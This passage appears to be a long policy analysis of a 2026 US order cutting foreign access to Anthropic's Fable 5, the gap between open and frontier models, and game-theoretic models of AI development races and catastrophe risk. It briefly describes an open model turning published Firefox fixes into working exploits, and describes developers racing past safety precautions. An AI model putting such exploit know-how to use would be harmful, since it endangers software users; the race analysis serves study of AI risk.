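Commerce's best argument is probably distillation, since a foreign company that trains its own model on a chatbot's answers in a sense acquires the technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* offers a good reply. American rules don't treat giving a foreigner in the United States a finished program as a deemed export, even though a skilled engineer can work backwards from it to something like its source code. The possibility of laborious copying shouldn't make access to a chatbot an export either. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein has raised a narrower theory, that a single answer might be controlled technology if it contained what someone needed to make an item already under control. That theory seems easier to defend, but the letter covered the two models as a whole.

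On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, a Fable 5 customer with employees in Canada, sued in federal court in Washington to have the order struck down, arguing that Commerce had gone beyond the powers Congress gave it. It also argued that the models count as "informational materials", which American sanctions law protects from this kind of control. A week later, Lutnick dropped the order in return for promises from Anthropic. This removed most of what Legion wanted the court to undo, but it was not an admission that Commerce had no power to issue the order.

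The order's legal weakness does little to protect a foreign buyer, because Anthropic complied the same evening and a court case can take months or years. A British hospital couldn't have challenged the order in a British court.

### What has replaced the order

Washington now relies mostly on promises from the companies and on private requests to them. *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports Lutnick as saying that Anthropic had agreed to look for and deal with security risks, help write standards for future models and report malicious activity. Anthropic's own list also includes giving government testers early access to any model that significantly advances capabilities relevant to national security, and lending them staff and computing power.

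These promises build on an executive order that Trump signed on 2 June, ten days before the letter. Accounts differ on how binding the order is. Martin (2026) wrote in *Anthropic cuts top-tier AI access after US foreigner ban* that it requires up to a month of federal vetting before release, while Mayer Brown describes it as setting up voluntary cooperation. Mayer Brown's description fits better with the White House having to ask OpenAI for a limited launch.

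The requests continued in September, when the White House wanted to review new OpenAI and Anthropic models before Britain's AI Security Institute tested them, according to Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*. It had dropped this demand by 11 October, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), which relayed a report first published by the Telegraph. Куницына (2026), in *Британия вернула себе статус привилегированного партнера США в сфере ИИ*, credits the reversal to pressure from Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister. The article appeared on a Russian state news site, a weak source for what happened in London and Washington, but if true, its account would be encouraging because it would mean that an ally can sometimes persuade the White House to change its mind.

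A private request is easier to reverse than a regulation, but harder for a buyer to plan for. Mayer Brown suggested that the Commerce Department could publish the technical thresholds at which a model would concern it. Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law. Without such a process, a foreign ministry can't tell whether it will be able to use the next model on launch day, and may learn about a restriction only when the model doesn't become available.

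### Allies as a side effect

Much of the evidence fits Leicht's view that allies lost Fable 5 as a side effect of a domestic worry. The legal grounds concerned hostile intelligence services, but the ban treated Canada and China alike. It also took the models away from Americans, which nobody trying to pressure allies would have wanted.

Britain's experience is the best support for this view. Its AI Security Institute had helped to test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, so Britain had done about as much as an ally could to earn special treatment. It asked for an exemption, and White House officials said there was "zero chance" (Koopman, 2026, *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban*). If officials had wanted to pressure Britain, they would presumably have asked for something in return.

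Others suspected that the order was aimed at Anthropic, which was already fighting the administration over military contracts. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Dean Ball, Leicht's co-author on *The Race Worth Winning*, said he couldn't tell whether the order was an attack on the company or extreme caution about national security. If the dispute was only with Anthropic, a contract with another American developer would protect buyers well. The limits on GPT-5.6 two weeks later suggest that it wouldn't have, since most of OpenAI's customers couldn't get its newest model, though they kept everything they already had.

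Kahn also quotes a cybersecurity researcher, Peter Girnus, who thought Anthropic had brought this on itself by describing its product as a weapon in its publicity. His criticism has some merit, since Anthropic had said that Mythos was too dangerous for general release. The models most likely to be restricted are therefore those that developers and governments consider most dangerous, and foreign cyber-defence agencies want those models more than anyone else does.

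*The Digital Sovereignty Brief #3*, from the newsletter Information Matters, argues that the reversal is not reassuring because it proves that a working off switch exists and can be used again. This is correct, but the newsletter's example of a British hospital, law firm or bank losing Claude for 19 days is exaggerated, because all of Anthropic's other models kept working.

### A short interruption

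Fable 5 became unavailable after three days on sale. Hardly anyone could have rebuilt an important service around it by then, and customers could return to Opus 4.8, which many had presumably been using the week before. They lost the newer model's improvements for 18 days, about a fifth of the three months that Leicht thinks a model stays at the frontier. The foreign organisations that had just joined Anthropic's cyber programme probably lost less than the headlines implied, since the exemption for older models should have covered Mythos Preview.

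Commercial pressure to end the ban was also strong. Anthropic had recently been valued at $965 billion and had filed to sell shares to the public. TechRepublic's *Anthropic Fable 5 Withdrawal Exposes Sovereign AI Risks* reports that a trade association representing Amazon, Apple and Google wrote an open letter against the order. The Commerce Department had its own reason to back down, since it was collecting applications that month for its programme to sell American AI abroad. People close to the talks between London and Washington told TechRepublic that the administration might restore worldwide access through a deal with the companies, which it later did.

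This suggests that foreign customers have influential supporters in the United States and don't need to own a lithography company to get a model back. It doesn't quite show that money restored access, since Anthropic's known concessions were security commitments. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, calls the result a fragile truce. Anthropic made the commitments only to the US government, so allies got the model back without any promise about the next one.

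The commercial argument has another weakness. Americans lost Fable 5 only because Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so American and foreign users alike wanted the order lifted. A developer that could check nationality could obey the next order and keep its home market. American customers would then have much less reason to complain, and foreigners might wait longer for access. The exemption of 26 June already put American organisations first.

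This evidence suggests that a long ban on all American models is unlikely, but that access to the newest ones will quite likely be delayed by a few weeks again. A tax office can tolerate such delays if it keeps a second supplier and doesn't build anything vital on a model in its first month. They are a harder problem for a cyber-defence agency, because attackers may make good use of those weeks.

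### How governments responded

Britain has reacted most visibly, partly because it relies heavily on American models. A parliamentary committee warned in July that researchers could lose access to AI at the whim of a foreign power, according to Times Higher Education's *UK scientists at risk of losing AI access ‘at a whim’* (2026). Robert Trager, who directs an AI governance programme at Oxford, told Parliament that AI was becoming a core national capability, and he and his colleagues warned that the country couldn't count on access to the most advanced systems (Oxford Martin School, *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access*).

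In August the Financial Times reported that the Cabinet Office, which coordinates the British government, had ordered an urgent assessment of the effects of losing access to frontier models. According to Lumenova AI's *A Preview of Everyone's Problem* (2026), the business department was to study how much British firms would lose if they had to wait even a few weeks for a new model that their competitors were already using. It was also to study whether foreigners with that model could attack British systems before anyone had fixed the flaws it found. National security officials were worried that a future ban might last longer than June's.

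The Financial Times story, as Lumenova AI relays it, describes an order to estimate the cost of a cut-off and gives no figure, although people sometimes call this the British estimate. Lumenova AI sells software for managing AI risks, so it has an interest in making the exercise sound momentous, but the questions are sensible.

Researchers have mostly proposed modest measures. A University of Surrey paper recommends that governments add the loss of frontier AI to their national risk registers and to the terms on which they buy software. It also recommends that governments negotiate guarantees of access with each other instead of leaving this to commercial contracts, since no contract with Anthropic could have overridden Lutnick's letter. A useful guarantee would be a standing exemption for named allies, something like the licence-free status that the United Arab Emirates now has for chips.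 Washington could still withdraw the exemption, but it would have to do so deliberately, so allies would no longer lose access just because nobody had considered them.

The British government also has a £1.1 billion sovereignty plan. Experts quoted in SC Media UK's *Breaking Down The UK Government’s AI Sovereignty Plan* see it as a move from abstract policy towards practical control. But the plan can't replace American models, because its budget is well under 1% of what Leicht thinks a frontier developer would cost. The think tank IPPR now considers it a realistic possibility that critical systems could lose their foreign supply. IPPR's *Locked in* argues that governments spending billions on sovereignty are still unclear about how much control they can achieve.

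Some Europeans expected a cut-off for a different reason. *Europe 2031*, a report published the day before the order, predicted that the continent would lose access to frontier AI once world demand exceeded the available computing power. The New Statesman (2026) interviewed one of its authors, the investor Judith Dada, who worried that Europeans might be unable to afford AI that could cure diseases. The magazine thought Britain was better placed than the EU to deal with American restrictions. A shortage would be harder to reverse than the June order because lobbying by a trade association would not increase the supply of chips.

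### Washington's trouble with its own supplier

The US government has also found that paying for a model doesn't give it control. The Pentagon wanted to be free to put the AI it bought to any lawful use, but Anthropic wanted exceptions for autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance of Americans. When they couldn't agree, Trump ordered federal agencies in February to stop using Anthropic's models. In early March the Pentagon declared the company a "supply chain risk", which barred the armed forces from using its models and contractors from using them in government work.

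Anthropic challenged this in court. In August a federal court in California found that a parallel designation, under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. Anthropic asked the full court in October to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026), but the ruling still stood in mid-November.

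*Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, explains that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. Foreign governments could make the same argument about every American developer, because the owner of a hosted model can always change it. A defence ministry in Warsaw has more reason to worry than the Pentagon, since Anthropic is subject to American courts and regulators. The Pentagon could also turn to other American developers, while the Polish ministry would have to choose among the same few foreign companies, any of which the American government could restrict.

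The dispute can also affect allies directly. A European arms company that sells to the Pentagon presumably could not use Claude for that work, whatever its own government thought of Anthropic. An allied army that built its planning software on Claude in January would have found by March that its American partners had to stop using the model.

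## How much the gap to the frontier matters

The choice between building, buying and downloading models depends heavily on the frontier gap, which is how far the alternatives trail the best models. If a free open model can do nearly everything the best American model does, losing access to the American one is a nuisance, and a $500 billion coalition to replace it would be a waste. If the open model is far behind, it is a poor fallback, and Leicht's insistence on frontier access looks right. Estimates of the gap in late 2026 range from three to ten months, depending on who measures it and how.

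### The gap in months

The time gap is usually measured by finding how much earlier a closed model first matched an open model's score. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, did this on 3 December with the Progress Index, which Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced in October to compare models over time. The best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The best open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, which a Claude model had reached 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, was 177 days behind.

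The lag was only 64 days when Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November. It has grown by a day every day since and will keep growing until someone publishes a better open model. A government that relies on open models therefore faces the lag at release plus the wait for the next release. Raschka's figures for earlier models show no clear trend. Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind when Meta published it in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in 2025, and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind this summer.

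Using an index that combines many benchmarks, Epoch AI put open models' average lag behind the frontier at three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. The May gap was 8 points on the index, about what OpenAI gained between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. These estimates are rough, and the range for GPT-5.5 (155 to 166) overlaps with the range for Kimi K2.6 (148 to 159), which was then among the best open models.

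Government testers usually find a longer lag, such as the eight months that CAISI reported for DeepSeek V4 Pro. CAISI (2026) found that GLM-5.2, which Z.ai published in June, matched an American model from December 2025 on overall ability and one from February 2026 on cyber tasks. UK AISI also found GLM-5.2 four months behind on short cyber tasks, but nearly seven months behind on long simulated attacks. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, puts Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture.

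The gap is harder to measure for middle powers' own models, because few of them appear in these comparisons. The score of 47 for South Korea's Motif 3 probably comes from an older set of tests and so isn't comparable with the scores below. Kimi K3.1 Pro led every open model on the Progress Index, so any open model from a middle power, including Mistral's Large 4, was more than three months behind on that measure. Amazon has far more money than any national programme and is six months behind, so a middle power is unlikely to have done much better.

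### Why the benchmarks disagree

Artificial Analysis also publishes an Intelligence Index, a combined score for current models, and changed its tests in October. The best open model was 3 points behind the leader in the old version and is 12 points behind in the new one, where Claude Opus 5.5 scores 58 and Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 46. However, Moonshot had not yet published Kimi's weights, and the best models anyone could download at the time scored 32, less than Anthropic's small model, Claude Haiku 5.5.

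The size of the gap varies a lot between the tests in the index:

| What the test asks of a model | Best closed model | Best open model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Code changes that a software project would accept | 46% | 28% |
| Scientific research tasks on a computer | 63% | 34% |
| Hard expert questions in many subjects | 68% | 37% |
| Unsolved-style physics problems, hardest subset | 72% | 45% |
| General work at a computer's command line | Below 67% | 67% |

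Most of the new index uses private questions or answers, which developers can't train on. Sridhar Ramaswamy, who runs the cloud company Snowflake, asked whether open models had really been catching up or whether the old tests had leaked, according to VnExpress' *Mô hình AI mở của Trung Quốc có thể kém hơn ước tính* (2026). Nathan Lambert, a co-founder of the research company Trillium Labs and a supporter of open models, thought the old ranking had overrated open models.

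Other evidence also points to leakage. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found open models four to six months behind on public tests but eight to ten months behind on private ones. Still, leakage can't explain the whole jump from 3 points to 12. Artificial Analysis dropped three tests and added two at the same time. The new tests require long, difficult work, which open models may be worse at.

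Developers' own charts are the least reliable evidence of the gap. Moonshot published results on 35 benchmarks with Kimi K3 in July. The model beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them and Claude Fable 5 on 12, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). A week later, UK AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3 was far behind the best American models at building exploits.

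Some errors in measuring the gap make open models look worse than they are. Artificial Analysis ran Opus 5.5 at its maximum effort setting, where the model reasons for longer and costs about $10 a task. At low effort it costs about $1 a task and scores 35, well below Kimi K3.1 Pro's 46, so a ministry that buys the low setting isn't getting frontier performance. UK AISI thinks it slightly underestimated open models, because it didn't adjust its set-up to get the best out of them. Official testers also switch off the American models' outer filters for cyber tests. Ordinary foreign customers can't do this, so their security teams might find that the stronger model refuses the job.

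These comparisons count only models the public can use, so they may understate the gap. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. Government restrictions could make the comparisons much more misleading. If Washington reserved the strongest models for approved American companies, the published gap would shrink while everyone else's real disadvantage grew.

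For planning purposes, a gap of six to ten months is probably a better estimate for difficult and unfamiliar work than the headline figure of three months, though the practical gap for routine work may be close to zero.

### What could widen or narrow it

Open models keep up partly through distillation, or training on stronger models' answers. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that this reliance may explain Kimi K3's poor results on exploits. This is plausible because American companies filter their models' answers about hacking, and distillation can teach a model only what those answers contain. Tighter limits on distillation could also hold open models back in other fields.

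AI-assisted research could widen the gap even without restrictions on access, because the leaders can use their newest models before anyone else has them. The size of this effect is uncertain.

Followers may also run out of money. Leicht points out that if following costs a steady fraction of what leading costs, while customers mostly pay the leaders, a follower's losses grow with each generation of models. Some would presumably give up. Governments could also reduce the supply of open models. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* (2025) warned that serious misuse might force even China to hold back open releases.

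The best evidence that the gap is narrowing comes from the length of the tasks models can handle. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures tasks by how long they would take a skilled person and finds the length at which a model succeeds half the time. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) fitted trends to METR's data and found that closed models could handle tasks 1.74 times as long as open models could, a lag of 4.4 months. But the length was doubling every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months.

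A government shouldn't plan on the gap continuing to narrow at the same pace. Catching up is usually fastest when there is plenty left to copy, so progress in open models may slow as the gap closes. Mozilla also makes open software and so has an interest in the trend being real, but UK AISI found narrowing too. It measured a cyber gap of six to ten months for most of 2025 and four to seven months in mid-2026. It cautioned that open models might not repeat the large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. GLM-5.3 largely did, judging by Fasano and colleagues' comparison with Mythos Preview.

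### Work that can use a weaker model

Participants in the June workshop that Stanford FSI summarised thought many national AI plans depend on distinguishing uses that need frontier AI from those for which "good enough" AI will do, which governments haven't yet done.

A weaker model is enough for work that has to meet a standard and gains little from exceeding it. Once a translated tax form is accurate, a more capable model adds nothing. The same goes for sorting letters, transcribing meetings or answering questions about bus passes. Weaker models are now enough for some more valuable work too. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that brought Anthropic more than $65 billion in annual revenue. They say nobody used DeepSeek-R1, the open model that drew wide attention in January 2025, for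 economically valuable work.

For these uses, the open model's lower price may matter more than its lag. On tasks that both models solved every time, UK AISI found that Opus 4.6 cost about $15 a task and GLM-5.2 about $6. An open model won't always save money, though, because some closed models are cheap too. GPT-6.1 Sol scores within 4 points of Opus 5.5 on the Artificial Analysis index at about an eighth of the cost.

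Many organisations also adopt AI more slowly than new models are released. A hospital that takes 18 months to approve new software will be using old AI whichever supplier it picks, and the approval process holds it back more than the gap to the frontier does.

Mozilla's rule of thumb is that either kind of model will do for tasks that would take a person less than eight hours. The gap matters more on longer tasks because small errors accumulate. Suppose one model gets each step right 99% of the time and another 98%. Over 100 steps, if any mistake ruins the result, the better model succeeds 37% of the time and the weaker one 13%. Real agents can correct some of their mistakes, so the difference is usually smaller, but accumulated errors help explain why GLM-5.2 did worse on UK AISI's long attacks than on its short tasks.

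### Where a small lead decides the outcome

The gap to the frontier matters most when the user is competing against someone. A company in a patent lawsuit, for example, cares how its model compares with the other side's, so the quality it needs rises whenever the opponent upgrades.

In cyber defence, the relevant opponent is usually a criminal using an open model. An agency running the same model is at a disadvantage because fixing a flaw everywhere takes longer than exploiting it once.

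Publishing a security fix can help attackers. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes an experiment with Firefox, whose developers publish the code of security fixes before the updated browser reaches users. GLM-5.3 used the published fixes to identify the flaws and built working attacks on six releases of the browser before users had received the updates that would have protected them.

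Defenders therefore need a lead longer than the time they take to fix flaws. If open models catch up in the four to seven months that UK AISI measured, an agency that gets each new closed model a month late loses between a seventh and a quarter of its lead. Ordinary precautions, which Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has urged organisations to invest in, still help, but they don't find unknown flaws.

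Some defence work probably belongs in the same category, and so does AI research. These uses require few licences, so a country might need the best model for a few thousand people and a much cheaper one for everybody else. Stanford's participants thought such narrow, high-end uses could be the main purpose of assured-access deals.

### Carnegie's four futures

Nobody knows how large the gap will be in 2028, and a government choosing a strategy now has to allow for several answers. At the Carnegie Endowment, Winter-Levy (2026), in *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, written with Alasdair Phillips-Robins and Teddy Tawil, sorts the possibilities by two variables. One is the speed of progress at the frontier. The other is the "frontier premium", their name for the gap between the best systems and open or cheap ones. Together they make four worlds:

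| | Slower progress | Faster progress |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Small gap | Adopt for Advantage | Transform or Die |
| Large gap | Tiered Access | Chokepoint World |

In Chokepoint World, the most dangerous scenario for middle powers, one company or a small group has systems that nobody else can copy. Large amounts of compute produce dramatic gains, developers learn to stop distillation, and American export controls keep China short of chips. Washington then has a reason and the means to restrict the best models. Allied governments might get some access, but the public would not get the strongest systems. Winter-Levy advises some middle powers to secure a position in the AI supply chain, or some other interdependence, that would make the United States reluctant to cut them off.

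Sensible strategies for the other worlds follow from the two variables. In Tiered Access, exporters can presumably still ration the best models, but slower progress gives a country time to negotiate its tier, so long contracts and assured-access deals make sense. In Transform or Die, strong AI is available to almost everyone and changes economies very quickly, so a country would do better to spend on retraining workers, reorganising public services and defending against misuse than on building its own frontier model. In Adopt for Advantage, the calmest world, the countries that use ordinary AI best do well, so it makes sense to focus on using it well, which is roughly what the Tony Blair Institute already recommends.

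Winter-Levy recommends supply-chain leverage because it is useful in almost all of these worlds, and most useful in the worst ones. This advice is sound for the Netherlands but of limited use to Portugal. Where the right choice is unclear, Winter-Levy advises governments to gather information, keep their options open and hedge, but warns against waiting for certainty, citing Taiwan's early investment in semiconductors and China's in electric vehicles. Both examples are famous because they succeeded, so they are weak evidence of how often such investments succeed.

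The pace of progress and the length of the lag aren't independent, as Winter-Levy notes, because heavy spending on compute could increase both. Faster progress could also make a follower's models much less useful as substitutes even if the lag stayed the same. On Mozilla's figures, a lag of 4.4 months means that closed models can handle tasks 1.74 times as long as open models can. If AI-assisted research doubled the pace of progress and the lag didn't change, the ratio would be about 3.

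In late 2026, how much the gap matters depends on the use. Progress is fast, and for most office work the gap is small, which resembles Transform or Die. For finding software flaws, the gap is large enough to matter, and the US government has already restricted access once, which looks more like the beginning of Chokepoint World. A single national strategy for both uses would probably be wrong for one.

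### What a fallback is worth

A simple calculation can show how these considerations affect a budget. The yearly value of a fallback is

p × d × L × g

where p is the chance of a cut-off in a given year, d is the share of the year it lasts, L is what the country would lose in a whole year with no substitute, and g is the share of that loss the fallback avoids. The frontier gap enters through g. A fallback that can do nearly everything has a g close to 1, and one that fails at the important jobs has a low g.

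In this example with invented inputs, a country has a 50% chance each year of a cut-off as long as the 18-day one in June. It would lose $40 billion over a full year without frontier models or any replacement, and an open model would avoid 60% of that loss. The open model is then worth 0.5 × 18/365 × $40 billion × 0.6, or about $0.6 billion a year, as a fallback.

That would pay for a substantial reserve system. According to VnExpress, Dax Raad, a co-founder of the software company OpenCode, estimated that a single $6–7 million rack of high-end Nvidia machines could have handled nearly all the DeepSeek traffic on the marketplace OpenRouter on 27 October. OpenRouter is only part of the market, but $0.6 billion would buy about 90 such racks. If the country hadn't practised and its offices took nine of the 18 days to switch over, the reserve would be worth only $0.3 billion.

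A frontier project would cost $125 billion a year if it spent the coalition's budget over four years. It makes little sense as insurance against 18-day interruptions, so suppose there is a 5% yearly chance of a cut-off lasting the whole year. The free open model would avoid 60% of the loss, so the project could avoid at most the remaining 40%. To break even, 0.05 × 1 × L × 0.4 must equal $125 billion, so L must be at least $6.25 trillion, roughly a quarter of the combined yearly output of the European Union, Canada and Australia.

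No economy depends on AI to that extent today, but the result is sensitive to the inputs. If AI came to support a tenth of the members' output, L would be about $2.5 trillion, and the project would break even at a 12.5% yearly chance of a full cut-off. Someone who expects AI to run much of the economy by 2030 and doesn't trust Washington could reasonably accept those figures. Someone who expects open models to stay close to the frontier would raise the 60%, which weakens the case for the project. If open models avoided 90% of the loss, the project could prevent only the other 10%, and the break-even L in the original example would be $25 trillion, the members' entire output.

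The formula leaves out several things, some of them large, including what the models earn or save in years when nothing goes wrong. If the coalition's models brought in $100 billion a year, the net cost would be $25 billion and the break-even L would drop to $1.25 trillion, though Leicht expects governments to subsidise the project for some time. The formula also assumes that the loss grows at a constant rate, but a company can easily survive a week without its best model and go bankrupt after a year without it.

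The calculation also leaves out deterrence. A foreign government has less to gain from cutting off a country that has a good substitute, which should lower p. That would help against deliberate pressure, but not much against an order like June's, if allies were hit only as a side effect. Military stakes are even harder to include, because a finance ministry can't put a sensible monetary value on losing a war. The calculation doesn't count against the project any danger that another frontier developer might create for everybody else.

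## Whether more frontier developers make AI more dangerous

The calculation of a fallback's value left out the danger that a new frontier developer might create for everybody else. Developers competing to be first have a reason to skimp on precautions, and another competitor may push them to skimp more. Each new developer could also make a serious mistake or have its model weights stolen. If these effects are large, a country that builds a frontier model to protect itself makes the world less safe, including for its own citizens.

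### A race that trades safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) sets out the classic model of this problem, in which several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, which is how fast it could go with no precautions, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. The losers' precautions don't reduce this risk, because only the first AI counts in the model.

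A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival succeeds, where e is the teams' enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose every team knows every other team's capability, and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by Δ. The leader's safety level s then depends on what would tempt the runner-up to overtake:

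1. To overtake, the runner-up has to cut its own safety to just below s − Δ. It would then win, with an expected payoff of about s − Δ.
2. If it lets the leader win, it gets 1 − e whenever the leader's AI works, which is worth (1 − e)s.
3. It holds back as long as (1 − e)s is at least s − Δ, which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e.

The leader therefore chooses a safety level of Δ/e, up to the maximum of 1. If its lead (Δ) is 0.2 and enmity (e) is 0.5, the safety level is 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60%.

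To see how the number of teams affects risk, Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely. The n capabilities divide that range into n + 1 pieces of the same average length, so the average lead is μ/(n + 1). If μ is no larger than e, the lead never exceeds e, so the winner's average safety is μ/((n + 1)e) and the chance of disaster is 1 − μ/((n + 1)e), which matches the paper's formula. If μ is larger than e, some leads are long enough for complete safety, and the formula needs an extra term.

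| Teams | Average lead, as a share of μ | Chance of disaster if μ = e = 1 | Chance of disaster if μ = 2 and e = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 33% | 67% | 42% |
| 3 | 25% | 75% | 53% |
| 5 | 17% | 83% | 67% |

The increase in risk from row to row is more informative than the levels in this table, which aren't forecasts. The increase comes from the shrinking lead and appears in both columns. Setting μ to 1 is an extreme assumption, because it means that dropping all precautions gives a team an advantage equal to the gap between the best possible team and the worst. Risk is lower throughout the last column, where skill counts for twice as much.

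This race is safer when teams know less about capability. If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, the chance of disaster with μ = e = 1 is 50% for two teams, 67% for three and 80% for five. Extra teams add danger, with one exception. When each team knows only its own capability, only weak teams skimp on safety, and a large field is unlikely to have a weak winner. With μ = 10 and e = 0.5, the chance of disaster is 0.75% for two teams and 0.04% for five. This exception matters mostly where the danger is already small, and real developers know a lot about each other from public tests.

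### Entrants who trail the leaders

In the full-information race, the chance of disaster depends only on the gap between the top two teams. If their capabilities are 0.9 and 0.5 and enmity is 1, the chance of disaster is 60%. Adding a third team with a known capability of 0.3 doesn't change the risk. A third team at 0.7 halves the lead and raises the risk to 80%, and one at 0.95 raises it to 95%. A new team far ahead of the others would lower the risk. In the formula, risk rises with the number of teams because each new team's capability is random and may be near the top.

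The worry therefore applies much more to a frontier project than to a fast follower. Leicht's $500 billion coalition is meant to draw level with the American developers, which is the most dangerous position in this model. Switzerland's Apertus, or Japan's plan to build models for robots, would not change the race.

That conclusion depends on everyone knowing that the follower is behind and will stay there. Followers sometimes catch up faster than the leaders expect, as Z.ai did when GLM-5.3 roughly matched Mythos Preview's cyber skills within five months. A follower may also race when the leader pauses. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, modelled two states that each choose between racing and pausing. As in the older model, racing is most tempting when they are nearly level. But in some cases the leader pauses because it fears a catastrophe, and the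 follower races because it sees a small chance to overtake. A government project that is a year behind could do this if its backers cared more about catching up than about the danger.

Enmity also matters. Armstrong and colleagues give all teams the same enmity, but the overtaking argument applies to each rival separately. The leader can choose a safety level of up to 0.5 against an ally that trails by 0.1 and has an enmity of 0.2, but only up to 0.3 against an adversary that trails by 0.3 and has an enmity of 1. The adversary sets the limit even though it is further behind, so adding the ally does not lower it. A joint European and Canadian laboratory might be fairly content to see an American one succeed. It would then do less harm than the model's standard case suggests, unless transatlantic relations got much worse, which is the situation that would make its members want to build it.

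### What later models add

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race over many rounds. In each round, a team develops either safely, which reduces its earnings, or unsafely, which doesn't and is one and a half times as fast. The prize for finishing first is far larger than anything a team earns along the way. A team that always develops unsafely risks losing everything. The simulated teams copy the strategies that earn the most.

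The teams do better collectively by playing safe once that probability exceeds 33%, however many of them there are. But if they copy successful rivals, they move towards safe play only above a higher threshold, which is 78% with two teams, about 88% with three and 94% with five. Between 33% and the threshold, all the teams would gain if they played safe, but they drift towards unsafe play. This range widens as teams are added because a larger group is more likely to include one that cuts corners and wins. Han and colleagues also found that in a very long race, safe play is often the norm and too much caution can reduce the benefits. That finding covers only the teams' own gains and leaves out harm to the public.

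Even in this game, who competes with whom matters as well as the number of competitors. Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, placed the same players on networks where a few compete with many others and most compete with only a few. Unsafe play fell under almost all conditions. They suggest that regulators could focus on the few well-connected players, whose behaviour spreads to the rest.

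A more recent model, in Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), is closer to today's industry. In it, three developers race from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. They take 18 months and face a 75% chance of catastrophe. Both figures are inputs taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the model, if the developers followed a common rule on how much computing power goes to research, they would take 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would be about 4%.

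Competition for the prize explains most of that difference in Gan's main case. The rest arises because each developer bears only part of the danger its speed creates. If the industry's total hazard at a given pace stays the same, adding developers makes each one race harder. If each newcomer brings its own hazard, individual developers may slow down a little, but the total risk still rises in Gan's examples. One developer slowing down alone achieves much less than a common rule, because its rivals slow down only part of the way. Gan expects the White House accord that six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026 to have little effect on speed, because it requires safety audits but does not limit pace.

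Economists disagree about whether fear of a catastrophe would restrain competitors in an AI race. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that it wouldn't once a race is under way. If a catastrophe would ruin everyone, a competitor suffers the same loss whether it or its rival deploys first, so only the prize affects its decision. Roussel and colleagues find that fear would restrain competitors if the expected harm from losing control is high enough, and in part of their model each state pauses even if the other doesn't.

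The main disagreement is over whether a player can lower the risk by holding back. Roussel and colleagues assume it can, while Tan assumes the rival will go ahead anyway. Both models have only two players, but Tan's assumption becomes more plausible as the number of developers grows, because it is more likely that at least one will go ahead.

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can watch each other and change speed at any time. When the hazard is low, the firms race. When it is high, constant racing is no longer stable, but pacing is, meaning that the firms stay close to the point that safety research has reached. In between, either outcome is possible. Pacing is harder to sustain when firms can hide their newest models for a while, because a firm that cheats can build a lead before anyone notices. Armstrong and colleagues found that knowing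 about rivals mostly adds danger, but in their model the race happens once and nobody can respond to what a rival does.

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for developers to slow down so that safety work could catch up, and Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk soon supported the call. A new government-owned developer would have to take part in any joint slowdown or weaken it.

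### People and language models in the race game

Only a few experiments test whether people behave as these models predict. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), 340 people completed an online experiment in pairs. Each person played a company that chose safe or unsafe development in every round. A safe choice moved the company forward one step, and an unsafe choice moved it one and a half. After the fifth round, the race had a 20% chance of ending each round, and whoever was ahead when it ended won a prize. The winner could then lose everything, with a probability that rose with its share of unsafe choices, up to a cap of 10%, 60% or 90%.

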